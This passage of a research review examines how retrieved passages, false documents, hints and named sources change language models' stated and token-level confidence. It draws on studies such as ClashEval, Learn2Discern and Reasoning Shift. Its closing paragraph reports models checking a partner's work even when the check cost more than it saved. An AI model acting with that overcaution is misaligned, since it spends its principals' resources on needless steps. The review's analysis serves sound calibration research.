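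The unchanged answers do not rule out inflation either. Suppose a model gives Wembley 45% and Old Trafford 40%, then gives Old Trafford 90% after reading a page about eels. This would be severe inflation, but the comparison would exclude it because the answer changed. A better experiment would fix one answer, keep the instructions the same, and measure that answer's probability with and without the page.

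Mistral's result on Natural Questions comes closest to the inflation that the default trust explanation allows for. Its predictive entropy fell from 2.23 to 1.78 even when its answer stayed the same. But the number of distinct meanings barely changed (1.70 to 1.64), so the model may just have worded its replies more uniformly under the ten-token limit. Overall, the experiment gives little support to the idea that an irrelevant passage makes a model more confident in the answer it already had.

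### Misleading context

There is better evidence that a relevant but false passage can leave a model confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) compared models' answers with no context, correct context and misleading context. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible false passages for the misleading condition. Three models (Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) answered each question 15 times in each condition. Zhou and colleagues called a question mostly correct if more than 60% of the answers were right, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

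Correct context fixed many wrong answers, and uncertainty fell on those questions. Uncertainty also became more concentrated at low values on questions that went from mostly correct to mostly wrong after a misleading passage, where a well-calibrated model would have become less certain. This effect was strongest for Gemma3-12B. Zhou and colleagues show these shifts as curves without giving averages, so the size of the shifts is unclear. They also tested gpt-oss-20B, a newer OpenAI model, on Natural Questions, and its uncertainty stayed fairly stable.

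The instructions may explain part of this result. When the prompt included context, it told models to answer only with facts from the sources and to say so if the sources were insufficient. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given a passage saying that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 presidential election, and it named him as president. A model following those instructions is in effect reporting what the source claims, and high confidence about that is reasonable. The thresholds also exclude questions that the model answered correctly between 40% and 60% of the time, where a misleading passage was most likely to have raised uncertainty.

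The measure of uncertainty is also unusual. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Uncertainty is K divided by the sum of (a + 1) over the K highest-scoring tokens, where a is each token's score. If the top two tokens score 20 and 18, the uncertainty is 2/(21 + 19) = 0.05. If both scores rise by 20, it halves to 0.025, but the tokens' relative probabilities are still 88% and 12%. Measured uncertainty can therefore fall because all the scores rose, even if the model favours its answer no more strongly. The experiment clearly shows that misleading passages produce consistent errors, but it is weaker evidence that they make those errors more probable than the instructions would justify.

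### How sure the model was beforehand

A model's initial confidence affects whether it adopts a false claim. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this with 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and news. They altered the answer in a relevant document by varying amounts. One document correctly listed a drug's maximum dose as 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When they changed the dose in the document to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg.

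When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was therefore much better at telling correct documents from incorrect ones.

In the three models whose token probabilities Wu and colleagues could see, the adoption rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for each 10-point increase in the probability of the model's own answer. Under the Bayesian benchmark, a source of fixed reliability shifts the log-odds of every answer by the same amount, so a model should switch only when its initial confidence is below some threshold. The actual decline was far more gradual. Either the size of the shift varied widely from question to question, as the dose example suggests, or token probability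 is a poor measure of how firmly a model holds an answer. GPT-4 also followed documents less often, and took more account of its initial confidence, when prompted to use its own judgment than when prompted to follow them strictly.

*ClashEval* also reports how documents affect confidence. The probabilities of the models' answers were spread almost evenly across the scale without a document, but bunched together at one end with one. When Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with and without the document and chose the one with the higher probability, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%. When they instead ranked each probability against others from the same condition and chose the answer with the higher rank, accuracy reached 75.4%, and the model kept its own answer more often. This suggests that having a document generally raised answer probabilities, so that 90% with a document was weaker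 evidence of a correct answer than 90% without one. Some of that rise was reasonable, because every document was relevant and contained an answer, but many of the answers were false.

### Newer models

Soudani and colleagues used Llama2-chat and a version of Mistral, which date from 2023 and 2024, and the models' answers were only a few words long. Newer studies of parts of the same question have mixed results for irrelevant text.

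*URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval systems, tests the effect of adding ten random documents to the ten found by a search. Most systems became less accurate and less certain on two of three tasks. The third task, which models already did well without documents, was unaffected. This fits the small rises in uncertainty for unchanged answers, although the random documents may have had their effect mainly by diluting the useful ones.

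In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found something closer to inflation in models that reason before they answer. When they placed long extracts from Shakespeare before maths problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning on one test fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415. To check that the text itself caused this, they took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again. It ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The share of continuations containing the word "maybe" fell from 23% to 9%. These results show unrelated text making a model less likely to question its work, but they don't measure the probability of the final answer.

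For false passages, recent results broadly agree with the older ones. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B ten retrieved passages for each of 5,008 questions, one at a time. The entropy of the first answer token averaged 1.22 for passages that two other models judged misleading, and 1.33 for the rest. Choosing the answer with the lowest entropy improved on using the search engine's top passage, so entropy carried some information about quality. But this rule picked a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than a random choice would (28.9%). These results compare passages only with each other, so they do not show whether a misleading passage leaves the model surer than no passage.

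*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports more favourable results. Across 2,000 answers from a retrieval system, entropy and the rate of fabricated answers had a correlation of 0.85. In a sample of 100 high-entropy failures, 67 involved a top-ranked passage that was on topic but factually contradictory, so bad passages sometimes did make the model less certain. Because the sample contained only high-entropy failures, it cannot show how often a false passage produced a wrong answer with low entropy, the failure that Hsu and colleagues describe.

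Text in the prompt may lower measured uncertainty partly because tokens the model can copy are easy to predict. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) studied search agents, which are models that run searches and read the results over many steps before answering. In the agent Tongyi-DeepResearch, tokens that also appeared in the retrieved documents had log-probabilities 0.50 higher on average than other tokens, which makes them about 1.65 times as probable. Kook and colleagues call this "copy inflation", since a token can be highly predictable because it is in the document, whether or not the document is relevant or right. The gap alone is weak evidence of copying, because common words appear in most documents and are easy to predict anyway. But when Kook and colleagues removed the documents from the context, the log-probabilities of copied tokens fell about twice as much as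 those of other tokens.

In a typical attempt, the agent copied 93% of its content tokens, so its confidence score was high almost everywhere. Even on questions where all eight attempts were wrong, the average score was 87% of its peak. The same pattern appeared in four other recent models, including Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1. Copying does not fully explain this, because excluding the copied tokens did not make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The score was still informative. Across all attempts by Tongyi-DeepResearch, it had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.91 for a simple measure of how many words of the final answer appeared in a retrieved document.

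## Whether text raises the confidence a model states

Unhelpful text can raise the confidence a model states, but the evidence comes from prompts that already gave the model good grounds for its answer. Confidence rose when researchers put unhelpful passages next to a correct one, or extracts from Shakespeare before nearly complete reasoning. It probably fell when a model had only unhelpful passages. Models seem to state about as much confidence after a false passage as after a true one.

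### Calibration with retrieved passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues asked four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to answer questions and state their confidence as a percentage. Two were ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two were versions of Llama and Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason at length. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer) and Bamboogle (150 multi-step questions). Each question came with three Wikipedia passages found by a search.

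Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. ECE averaged between 0.41 and 0.58 across the datasets, and AUROC between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the model and the search method. Calibration was worst on Bamboogle, where one model's ECE reached 0.76. Two other prompt styles gave similar averages.

These figures do not show that the passages inflated confidence, because the same models were worse calibrated without them. Average ECE ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 across models with a plain prompt and no passages, and from 0.42 to 0.55 with passages. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieved text brings up related facts, which helps a model identify gaps in its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the passages often contained the answer, so accuracy rose towards a level of confidence that was already too high.

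### Unhelpful passages next to a correct one

A controlled experiment tells us more. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two more passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The two extra passages were unrelated to the question, on topic but without the answer, or in support of a wrong answer. These are the results for two of the models, averaged over the four datasets and the three possible positions of the correct passage:

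| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two unrelated | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two on topic | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two contradicting | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Average confidence rose when the extra passages were unrelated or merely on topic, and stayed about level when they contradicted the correct one. Liu, Wang and colleagues plot these averages for Natural Questions and Bamboogle but don't tabulate them. The change in expected calibration error (ECE) gives a rough estimate of the rise. If the models were overconfident throughout and their accuracy stayed the same, unrelated passages raised confidence by about 7 points for Llama and 1 point for the DeepSeek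 model. If accuracy fell, the rise was smaller. Only Llama's result is reasonably clear, because the DeepSeek model's change in ECE was within the margin of error on every dataset.

The design does not show why confidence rose. In one condition the prompt contained only the correct passage, and in the others it contained two more, so the prompts differed in length and number of passages as well as in content. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to "information expansion", the idea that extra text creates false certainty even when it is irrelevant. To test this, they would need to vary the amount of text but keep the type of content the same, for example by adding one, two or ten unrelated passages to the correct one.

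We can avoid the problem by comparing only the prompts with three passages. Among these, confidence was lower with two contradicting passages than with two unrelated ones. The models may therefore have become less confident because of the conflict, while the extra text raised their confidence again. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead treat the unchanged confidence as a failure to respond to conflict.

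Even so, the models were far too confident for how often they were wrong. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to name the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. One of the three passages in its prompt gave the right planet, Rigel VII, and the other two each gave a different wrong one. The model noted the conflict, picked one of the wrong planets and stated 80% confidence. If the passages are equally reliable and the model has no other knowledge, its confidence in any of the three answers should be no more than a third.

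The experiment's design explains some of the poor calibration. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so both false passages must have supported the same one. If the passages are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a model that starts at even odds should give 80% to the answer that two passages support. In this experiment, that answer was always wrong. Llama's AUROC on these questions was between 0.29 and 0.40, so it was usually more confident when it was wrong. We would expect this from a model that sides with the majority, which is sensible when most passages are true.

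The order of the passages also mattered. When the passages contradicted each other, moving the correct one from first to last lowered Llama's ECE from 0.53 to 0.45 and raised its AUROC from 0.43 to 0.60. The order of three passages is no evidence of which one is true, so this difference is harder to defend than siding with the majority.

Llama-3.1-8B also answered the questions with only unhelpful passages in the prompt. With unrelated passages, its ECE averaged 0.27, compared with 0.54 with no passages, and its AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.59. Unrelated passages are unlikely to have made it much more accurate, so its confidence had probably fallen, perhaps because it detected that the passages lacked the answer. The comparison is rough because the results with and without passages come from separate tests that may have used different prompts. StrategyQA was also an exception, with ECE rising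 from 0.20 to 0.35. Still, this test is close to the case of the page about eels, and its results are evidence against the idea that default trust makes any answer seem well supported once a passage is present.

### True and false versions of one passage

Liu, Jain and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated after reading true and false versions of the same passage. They took documents that supported the answers to trivia questions and had GPT-4o summarise any longer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o then made the false versions by replacing every mention of the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, either before answering or just after.

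The models stated more confidence with the true version on only about 20% of questions (21.4% when asked before answering and 19.9% when asked after). The score counts ties as failures, so a model that always gave 95 would score zero. This may explain why the models scored far below the 50% that random numbers would get.

Ties were probably common. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. If a model gave the same maximum figure 90% of the time, independently for each version of a passage, at least 81% of its pairs would tie, so it could score at most 19%.

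The 20% figure therefore probably reflects near-maximum confidence with both true and false passages, and does not mean that false passages made the models more confident than true ones. Their confidence still varied with what they read. They stated more confidence with a true passage than with an unrelated one on 79% of questions when asked before answering, and on 66% when asked after. They seem to have responded to whether a passage was relevant, but much less to whether it was true.

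The true and false versions differ only in the answer they give, so a reader who does not know the answer has little chance of telling them apart, and no reader could score 100% on the comparison. But Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly with no passage, so the false version usually contradicted something it could recall and should have left it less confident than the true version did. It stated more confidence with the true version on only about 20% of questions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar pattern inside a model, where the components that produce its stated confidence depend on the answer it has chosen and hardly at all on whether that answer is right.

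A measure based on token probabilities did far better, separating the two versions on 84.8% of questions. It works out how probable the model finds the right answer after each version:

difference = log P(right answer | question, true version) − log P(right answer | question, false version)

In practice, Liu, Jain and colleagues average the logarithms over the tokens in the answer. The comparison succeeds if the difference is above zero.

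A model can pass this comparison without being able to tell which version is false. Suppose a model's answer always follows the passage in its prompt. It gives "Old Trafford" 95% after a page that places Manchester United there, and 2% after a page that places the club at Wembley. The difference in log probability is 3.9, so the model passes. A model that is less influenced by the passages, and goes from 75% to 65%, also passes, but with a difference of only 0.14. The measure therefore shows only that passages influence the model's answer. It also requires the right answer, so it can't be used to warn a user who doesn't already know it.

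Liu, Jain and colleagues also tried a measure that does not use the right answer. It scores how closely the model's output matches the parts of the passage it attends to most, then subtracts a score for how much the model draws on its stored knowledge. The result was higher for the true version on 79.2% of questions. This is better evidence that a false passage has a different effect inside the model, even when the stated confidence is the same. The difference could come from a conflict with what the model knows, or from GPT-4o's substitutions, which may have left the false versions slightly incoherent. Comparing the false versions with passages that contain an equally clumsy but harmless substitution would help separate these explanations.

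### A wrong answer shown first

A bare suggestion can raise stated confidence much more than an unrelated passage does. In *The Civilization Framework* (2026), models with limited means of checking their answers stated 45.5% confidence on average and were right 32.5% of the time. When they saw an incorrect answer first, their confidence rose to 69.2%, while their accuracy was 34.0%.

The result is exploratory, with no correction for the number of comparisons in the study. The suggested answers in this condition were also always wrong, so there was little reason to expect accuracy to rise with confidence. If the same source were usually right, a large rise in confidence could be reasonable. A fairer test of calibration would include right and wrong suggestions in the proportions the source normally produces.

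*The Civilization Framework* also compares its results with an earlier study of tool use, known as Confidence Dichotomy. By its account, being able to retrieve pages made models in that study more confident in wrong answers, while having tools to check their work by running something made them less confident.

### The same reasoning with more text before it

Rodionov and colleagues avoided the problem of changing answers by keeping the model's reasoning identical. As in their test of how soon a model stops reasoning, they cut the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, but then had the model rate its confidence in the partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Only the text before the problem varied. The table gives the share of problems on which the model chose "Almost certain".

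| Setting in which the model first wrote the reasoning | No added text | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | Earlier chat about other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After an earlier chat | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Confidence rose with every kind of added text, whichever setting the reasoning came from. It also rose with length. On reasoning from the first row, 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised the share of top ratings by 6 points, and 16,000 tokens raised it by 28. Both texts were Shakespeare, so this comparison separates length from content much better than the experiment with three passages does. When Rodionov and colleagues kept only half of the reasoning, the share of top ratings also rose, from 38% with no added text to 58% with 16,000 tokens.

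These percentages make the change in confidence look larger than it was. The model usually chose one of the top two ratings, which stand for 80–90% and 90–100%. If we take the midpoint of each range, the rise from 62.0% to 90.4% means average confidence rose from about 91% to 94%. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model usually gave 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which is statistically significant but adds less than a tenth of a point to the average.

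Rodionov and colleagues did not check whether the higher ratings were too high. If nearly all the solutions were right, the ratings may have become better calibrated, although the Shakespeare text was no reason to raise them. Long prompts might also make a model fall back on its usual rating. A test on problems where its usual rating is low would help rule this out.

Some evidence suggests that added text makes models worse at checking their work, which would make extra confidence harder to justify. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that two models had written about Olympiad-level problems with Shakespeare in the prompt, and inserted the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." The models then continued with the Shakespeare either kept in the prompt or removed. Gemma 4 31B reached the right answer 68.3% of the time with the Shakespeare and 71.8% without it. The difference was smaller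 for Qwen3.5-27B, at 68.5% with it and 69.3% without.

Default trust does not explain these results well. The prompt labelled the Shakespeare text "Old data", so it did not look like evidence about the problem. When Qwen3-32B mentioned the text in its reasoning, it called it irrelevant. Rodionov and colleagues suggest instead that models may be bad at estimating their confidence when a prompt is unlike those they trained on.

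It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest current models. Rodionov and colleagues measured stated confidence only in Qwen3-32B, and the experiments with true, false and unhelpful passages used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models do respond to irrelevant text in other ways, but the size of the effect varies widely. On the Olympiad-level problems, adding Shakespeare to the prompt shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 51% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's by 14%.

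### How confidence affects what a model does

Inflated confidence can mislead a person who reads the stated figure. It may also change what the model does, because models seem to use something like confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B to answer 1,000 four-option factual questions. They recorded each model's stated confidence and its token-level confidence, which they adjusted to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

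GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. When its token-level confidence had been 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and each 10-point increase in confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Once the analysis included confidence, a question's difficulty added little to the prediction of abstention. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token-level confidence, although it was worse than token-level confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

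Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity to test for cause and effect. They calculated the average difference in activity between questions on which the model had high and low confidence, then added or subtracted that difference while the model read new questions. At the strongest push towards low confidence, the model abstained 66.5% of the time. At the strongest push towards high confidence, it abstained 7.0% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

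This experiment is weaker evidence than the size of the effect suggests. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a wide gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference they calculated may partly reflect a preference for answering. If so, strengthening it would reduce abstention even if the model became no surer of its answer. They also did not alter stated confidence separately, so they showed only that it correlates with abstention.

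If GPT-4o's abstentions depend on its confidence, a page of text that raised its token-level confidence by 10 points without adding information would make it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this, because they added no text to the questions. Rodionov and colleagues found that Shakespeare in the prompt made models state higher confidence and finish reasoning sooner, but they did not establish that one caused the other.

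People who build systems around a model can also act on its stated confidence, for example by sending any answer below 90% to a person for review. If many answers are close to the cut-off, a small rise in confidence can greatly reduce the number reviewed. In one test, Qwen3-32B first wrote its reasoning without added text. Adding Shakespeare's text to the prompt then raised its average confidence on that reasoning by only about 3 points. Under a 90% rule, that would have cut the share of solutions sent for review from 38% to about 10%, even though the reasoning was identical.

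## Whether the rise follows the reliability of the source

A model that weighs testimony well gains a lot of confidence from a reliable source and little or none from an unreliable one. Small models hardly make this distinction, even when the prompt states exactly how often the source is right. Larger models do better when the prompt gives them a track record or the exact odds, but many still give extra weight to impossible statistics, popular outlets and repeated text.

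### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues tested three small models that reason before they answer: Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B. For each model, they took 800 four-option exam questions and picked one option per question, whether or not it was right. They then added a hint naming that option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", or the same hint from "my friend" or "my dog". Qwen and Gemma answered each question 500 times with each hint and 500 times without one. SmolLM3 answered 200 times in each condition. A model's sampling-based confidence in the hinted option is the share of times it chose that option.

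Every source raised confidence, including the dog. The professor's hint raised the log-odds of the hinted option by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, and the friend's had almost the same effect as the dog's. Under the Bayesian benchmark, Qwen's shifts would be justified if the professor were right 94% of the time and the dog 79% of the time. For Gemma, the figures were 91% and 73%. The dog's hint would raise an option that Qwen chose 30% of the time on its own to about 83%. Qwen's reasoning on one physics problem included the possibility that the dog knew basic physics.

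The average shift was about the same whether the model started at 10% or 90%. The hints also barely changed the proportions among the other three options. Both patterns match the Bayesian benchmark, so the models' updates had roughly the right form on average, but they were far too large for hints from a dog.

The shift varied a great deal between questions. For the dog's hint, its standard deviation was 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma, though some of that is sampling noise. When the dog's hint had a large effect on a question, the friend's usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. Wu and colleagues found that models adopt a document's answer less often as their initial confidence rises, but that the decline is gradual. Variation like this could explain why.

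A rise in confidence after a hint from the user's dog may be defensible, because a user who quotes their dog is probably joking about their own guess, so the hint carries some information about what the user thinks. This defence doesn't apply when the prompt states the source's accuracy outright.

### Stated accuracy from 0% to 100%

On 200 questions per model, Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma that an independent predictor had picked a particular option. They also gave the probability that the predictor was correct and said that it otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. This description exactly matches the Bayesian benchmark's assumptions. The table shows the average shift in log-odds.

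| Stated accuracy | Bayesian shift | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 1% | −3.50 | +1.68 | +2.83 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +1.95 | +4.31 |
| 100% | +∞ | +2.10 | +4.41 |

When the predictor is right 25% of the time, the benchmark shift is zero, but the share of answers choosing the predicted option still rose from 49% to 72% in Gemma and from 49% to 85% in Qwen. The share also rose, to 73% in Gemma and 79% in Qwen, when the predictor was never right, which means the predicted option had to be wrong.

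As the predictor's accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the Bayesian shift grows by 5.89, but Qwen's grew by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Gemma's shift changed so little that it was too high for bad predictors and too low for good ones, as if every predictor were right between 60% and 73% of the time. Qwen's shift at 95% is almost exactly correct, but this looks like a coincidence, since its shift was already 3.30 at 75%.

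The shortfall at the top of the table is partly due to a limit of the measurement. With 200 answers per question, the experiment can record log-odds of at most about 6, so if a model already favours an option, its measured log-odds cannot rise much. That limit cannot explain the positive shifts at 25% and below.

Both models became less confident in an option when told that a professor thinks it is *not* the answer, with an average shift of −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. When a predictor that is right 1% of the time picks an option, that is nearly the same evidence against it, with a Bayesian shift of −3.5, but the pick shifted Qwen by +2.8. Qwen apparently responded to the explicit denial but did not infer that a pick from a source that is almost always wrong should also count against the option.

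Describing the source as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" reduced the average shift more than giving a low accuracy did. The shift fell to 0.44 in both models, which would be appropriate for a source that is right about 34% of the time. The direction of the effect varied by question. In some of the reasoning that Guo and colleagues reproduce, the model rejected the suggestion because of the malicious intent, while in other cases it read the suggestion as an instruction to obey. This condition has no exact benchmark, because a liar who expects disbelief might name the right answer.

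Explicit warnings removed only about half of the effect. The hint appeared in a mock excerpt from a question-and-answer website, and nearly all the hinted options were wrong. A warning that the excerpt was untrusted, with an instruction not to rely on its answer, lowered the shift for the professor's hint from 3.67 to 1.71 in Qwen and from 3.60 to 2.06 in Gemma. For the dog's hint, the shift fell from 2.01 to 0.99 in Qwen and from 3.18 to 1.63 in Gemma. A model that followed the instruction completely would have shown no shift.

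All of these models have 2 to 4 billion parameters, because generating hundreds of reasoned answers per question would have taken too much compute with larger models. The results show a severe failure in small models but do not show how larger ones respond to the same statements.

### Track records and how far they extend

Larger models do use a source's record of accuracy. Guan (2026, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of 20 weekly river forecasts by two people in an invented village. One had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated from 0 to 100 how likely various claims were when one or the other forecaster endorsed them.

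On new river forecasts, all six models gave more credence to a claim from the better forecaster. A reader who starts at even odds and takes the records at face value should be about 40 points more confident in that forecaster's claim (90% against 50%). The gap was 41 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 38 for Sonnet, but only 19 for GPT-5 and 16 for Llama-3.3-70B. The last two gaps were too small by this standard, though a reader who doubts that 20 weeks is enough to judge a forecaster would also have a gap somewhat below 40.

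It is harder to judge how much to trust a good river forecaster on other subjects. Guan wrote two explanations for each of eight local events, one natural and one spiritual. A summer fever, for example, came either from the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. For natural causes, five of the models still favoured the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the forecasters' records about as much weight here as they did on river levels, which seems too much, because skill at predicting a river is little evidence of knowing what causes a fever. For spiritual causes, the better forecaster's advantage was never more than 6 points. Llama gave the records almost no weight for either kind of cause.

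Spiritual claims started close to zero, so they may have had little room to move. When the test was set in a world where spirits exist, they started between 26 and 63. The gap between natural and spiritual causes then disappeared in Qwen but remained in GPT-5, DeepSeek and both Claude models. Those four apparently treated the record as less relevant to spiritual causes than to natural ones.

The better forecaster's advantage on natural causes also depended on how he explained his method. It shrank by roughly 5 to 18 points in every model when he credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, although his record was the same. A strange method might be a fair reason to expect less skill elsewhere. But GPT-5's gap fell from 11.5 to −4.7 points, so it gave slightly less credence to the man who had been right 18 times than to the one who had been right 10 times.

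When the models had no record of a source's reliability, they judged sources largely by whether the speaker suited the wording. Guan reused two meaningless New Age statements from an earlier study. People in 24 countries had rated these statements 0.64 points more credible, on a seven-point scale, when they came from a scientist than when they came from a spiritual leader. The six models, each tested in two formats, instead favoured the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 cases. When equally meaningless statements used physics terms, the models favoured the scientist in 10 of 12 cases.

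### Judging a source and using the judgement

Most text comes without an accuracy record, so a model has to estimate how reliable the source is and then give that estimate the right weight. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested these steps separately with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. Thirteen models, the newest of them GPT-5, answered numerical questions. They then read a figure attributed to a named news site and answered again. The figures ranged from a third of the true value to three times it, and some were the true value. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which was scored by combining several published ratings.

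The models' answers changed by about the same amount whether a site was reliable or unreliable. For each model, the correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06. Popularity mattered about twice as much as reliability overall, but its correlation was only 0.07. These correlations may be low partly because Ashkinaze and colleagues measured changes in the units of each question, so a question about millions of people produces larger changes than one about the legs on an insect. A second measure avoids this by comparing two sites that made the same claim about the same question. The more reliable site produced the larger change 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

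To find out which step failed, they had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, so the models were moderately good at judging which sites to trust. The correlation between a model's own rating and the size of its change was 0.46. So the models misjudged the sites and also underused their own judgements. The 0.46 probably overstates how much the models normally rely on their own judgements, because asking for a rating draws attention to reliability. Even with this prompt, the correlation between the published scores and the size of the change was only 0.09.

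Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This improvement could come entirely from knowing more about the questions, which would not help when a model can judge a claim only by its source.

Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they use. They wrote workplace message threads in which a senior authority, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third-party reference disagreed about a figure for customer retention, return on advertising or disease prevalence. In different versions, one source gave its estimate alone, with a plausible method, with that method and valid statistics, or with that method and impossible statistics. Other versions used jargon that did not suit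 the question. Six models read the threads and gave their own estimates.

The measure of influence is the source preference index:

index = (ŷ − c)/(a − c)

The index is (ŷ − c)/(a − c), where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the focal source's estimate, and c is the average estimate of the other sources that take a position. An index of 0 means the model's estimate matches the others' average, and 1 means it matches the focal source's estimate. In one thread the others averaged about 82% and an analyst claimed 49%, with an impossibly narrow confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious and then estimated 52–55%. The midpoint of that range gives an index of (53.5 − 82)/(49 − 82) = 0.86.

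When no other source supported the focal source, describing a plausible method alone moved the models most of the way towards its estimate. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that additional movement. For Claude Opus 4.5, the index was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, at 0.48 with impossible statistics and 0.58 with valid ones.

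When the models reviewed the claim alone, they usually identified two of the three kinds of flaw. All six caught the impossibly narrow interval at least 95% of the time. Five caught an implausibly high correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 caught it only 20% of the time. The third flaw was a p-value lower than its test could produce, and no model caught it more than 23% of the time. The 74% figure pools all three flaws, so part of it reflects one that the models usually missed even when they reviewed the claim alone.

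For the other two flaws, the models failed to use an ability they had. The presence of other sources may not be the cause, because the tasks also differed, with the models reviewing a claim's statistics in one and producing an estimate in the other. When Pradhan and Goley told the models to check the statistics in the thread, any model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less.

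In the retention threads, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval in 12–29% of cases, but they still endorsed the source in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases. A high index can be reasonable, since a good method may deserve weight even if someone has miscalculated the interval. But a source with impossible numbers should not be more persuasive than one with no numbers.

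A model can misuse a judgement in ways other than trusting too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios in which they worked with an unreliable partner. At each of three stages, a model chose an action, such as delegating, checking the work, helping or taking over. The prompt stated the costs and the rules governing the partner's performance, which was enough to calculate the choice with the lowest expected cost.

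GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (97%). The other models did so in 57–82% of scenarios, and most often erred by being too cautious. Of 32 scenarios where checking was not worth its cost, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models checked even though the check cost 0.30 and lowered expected losses by only 0.046.

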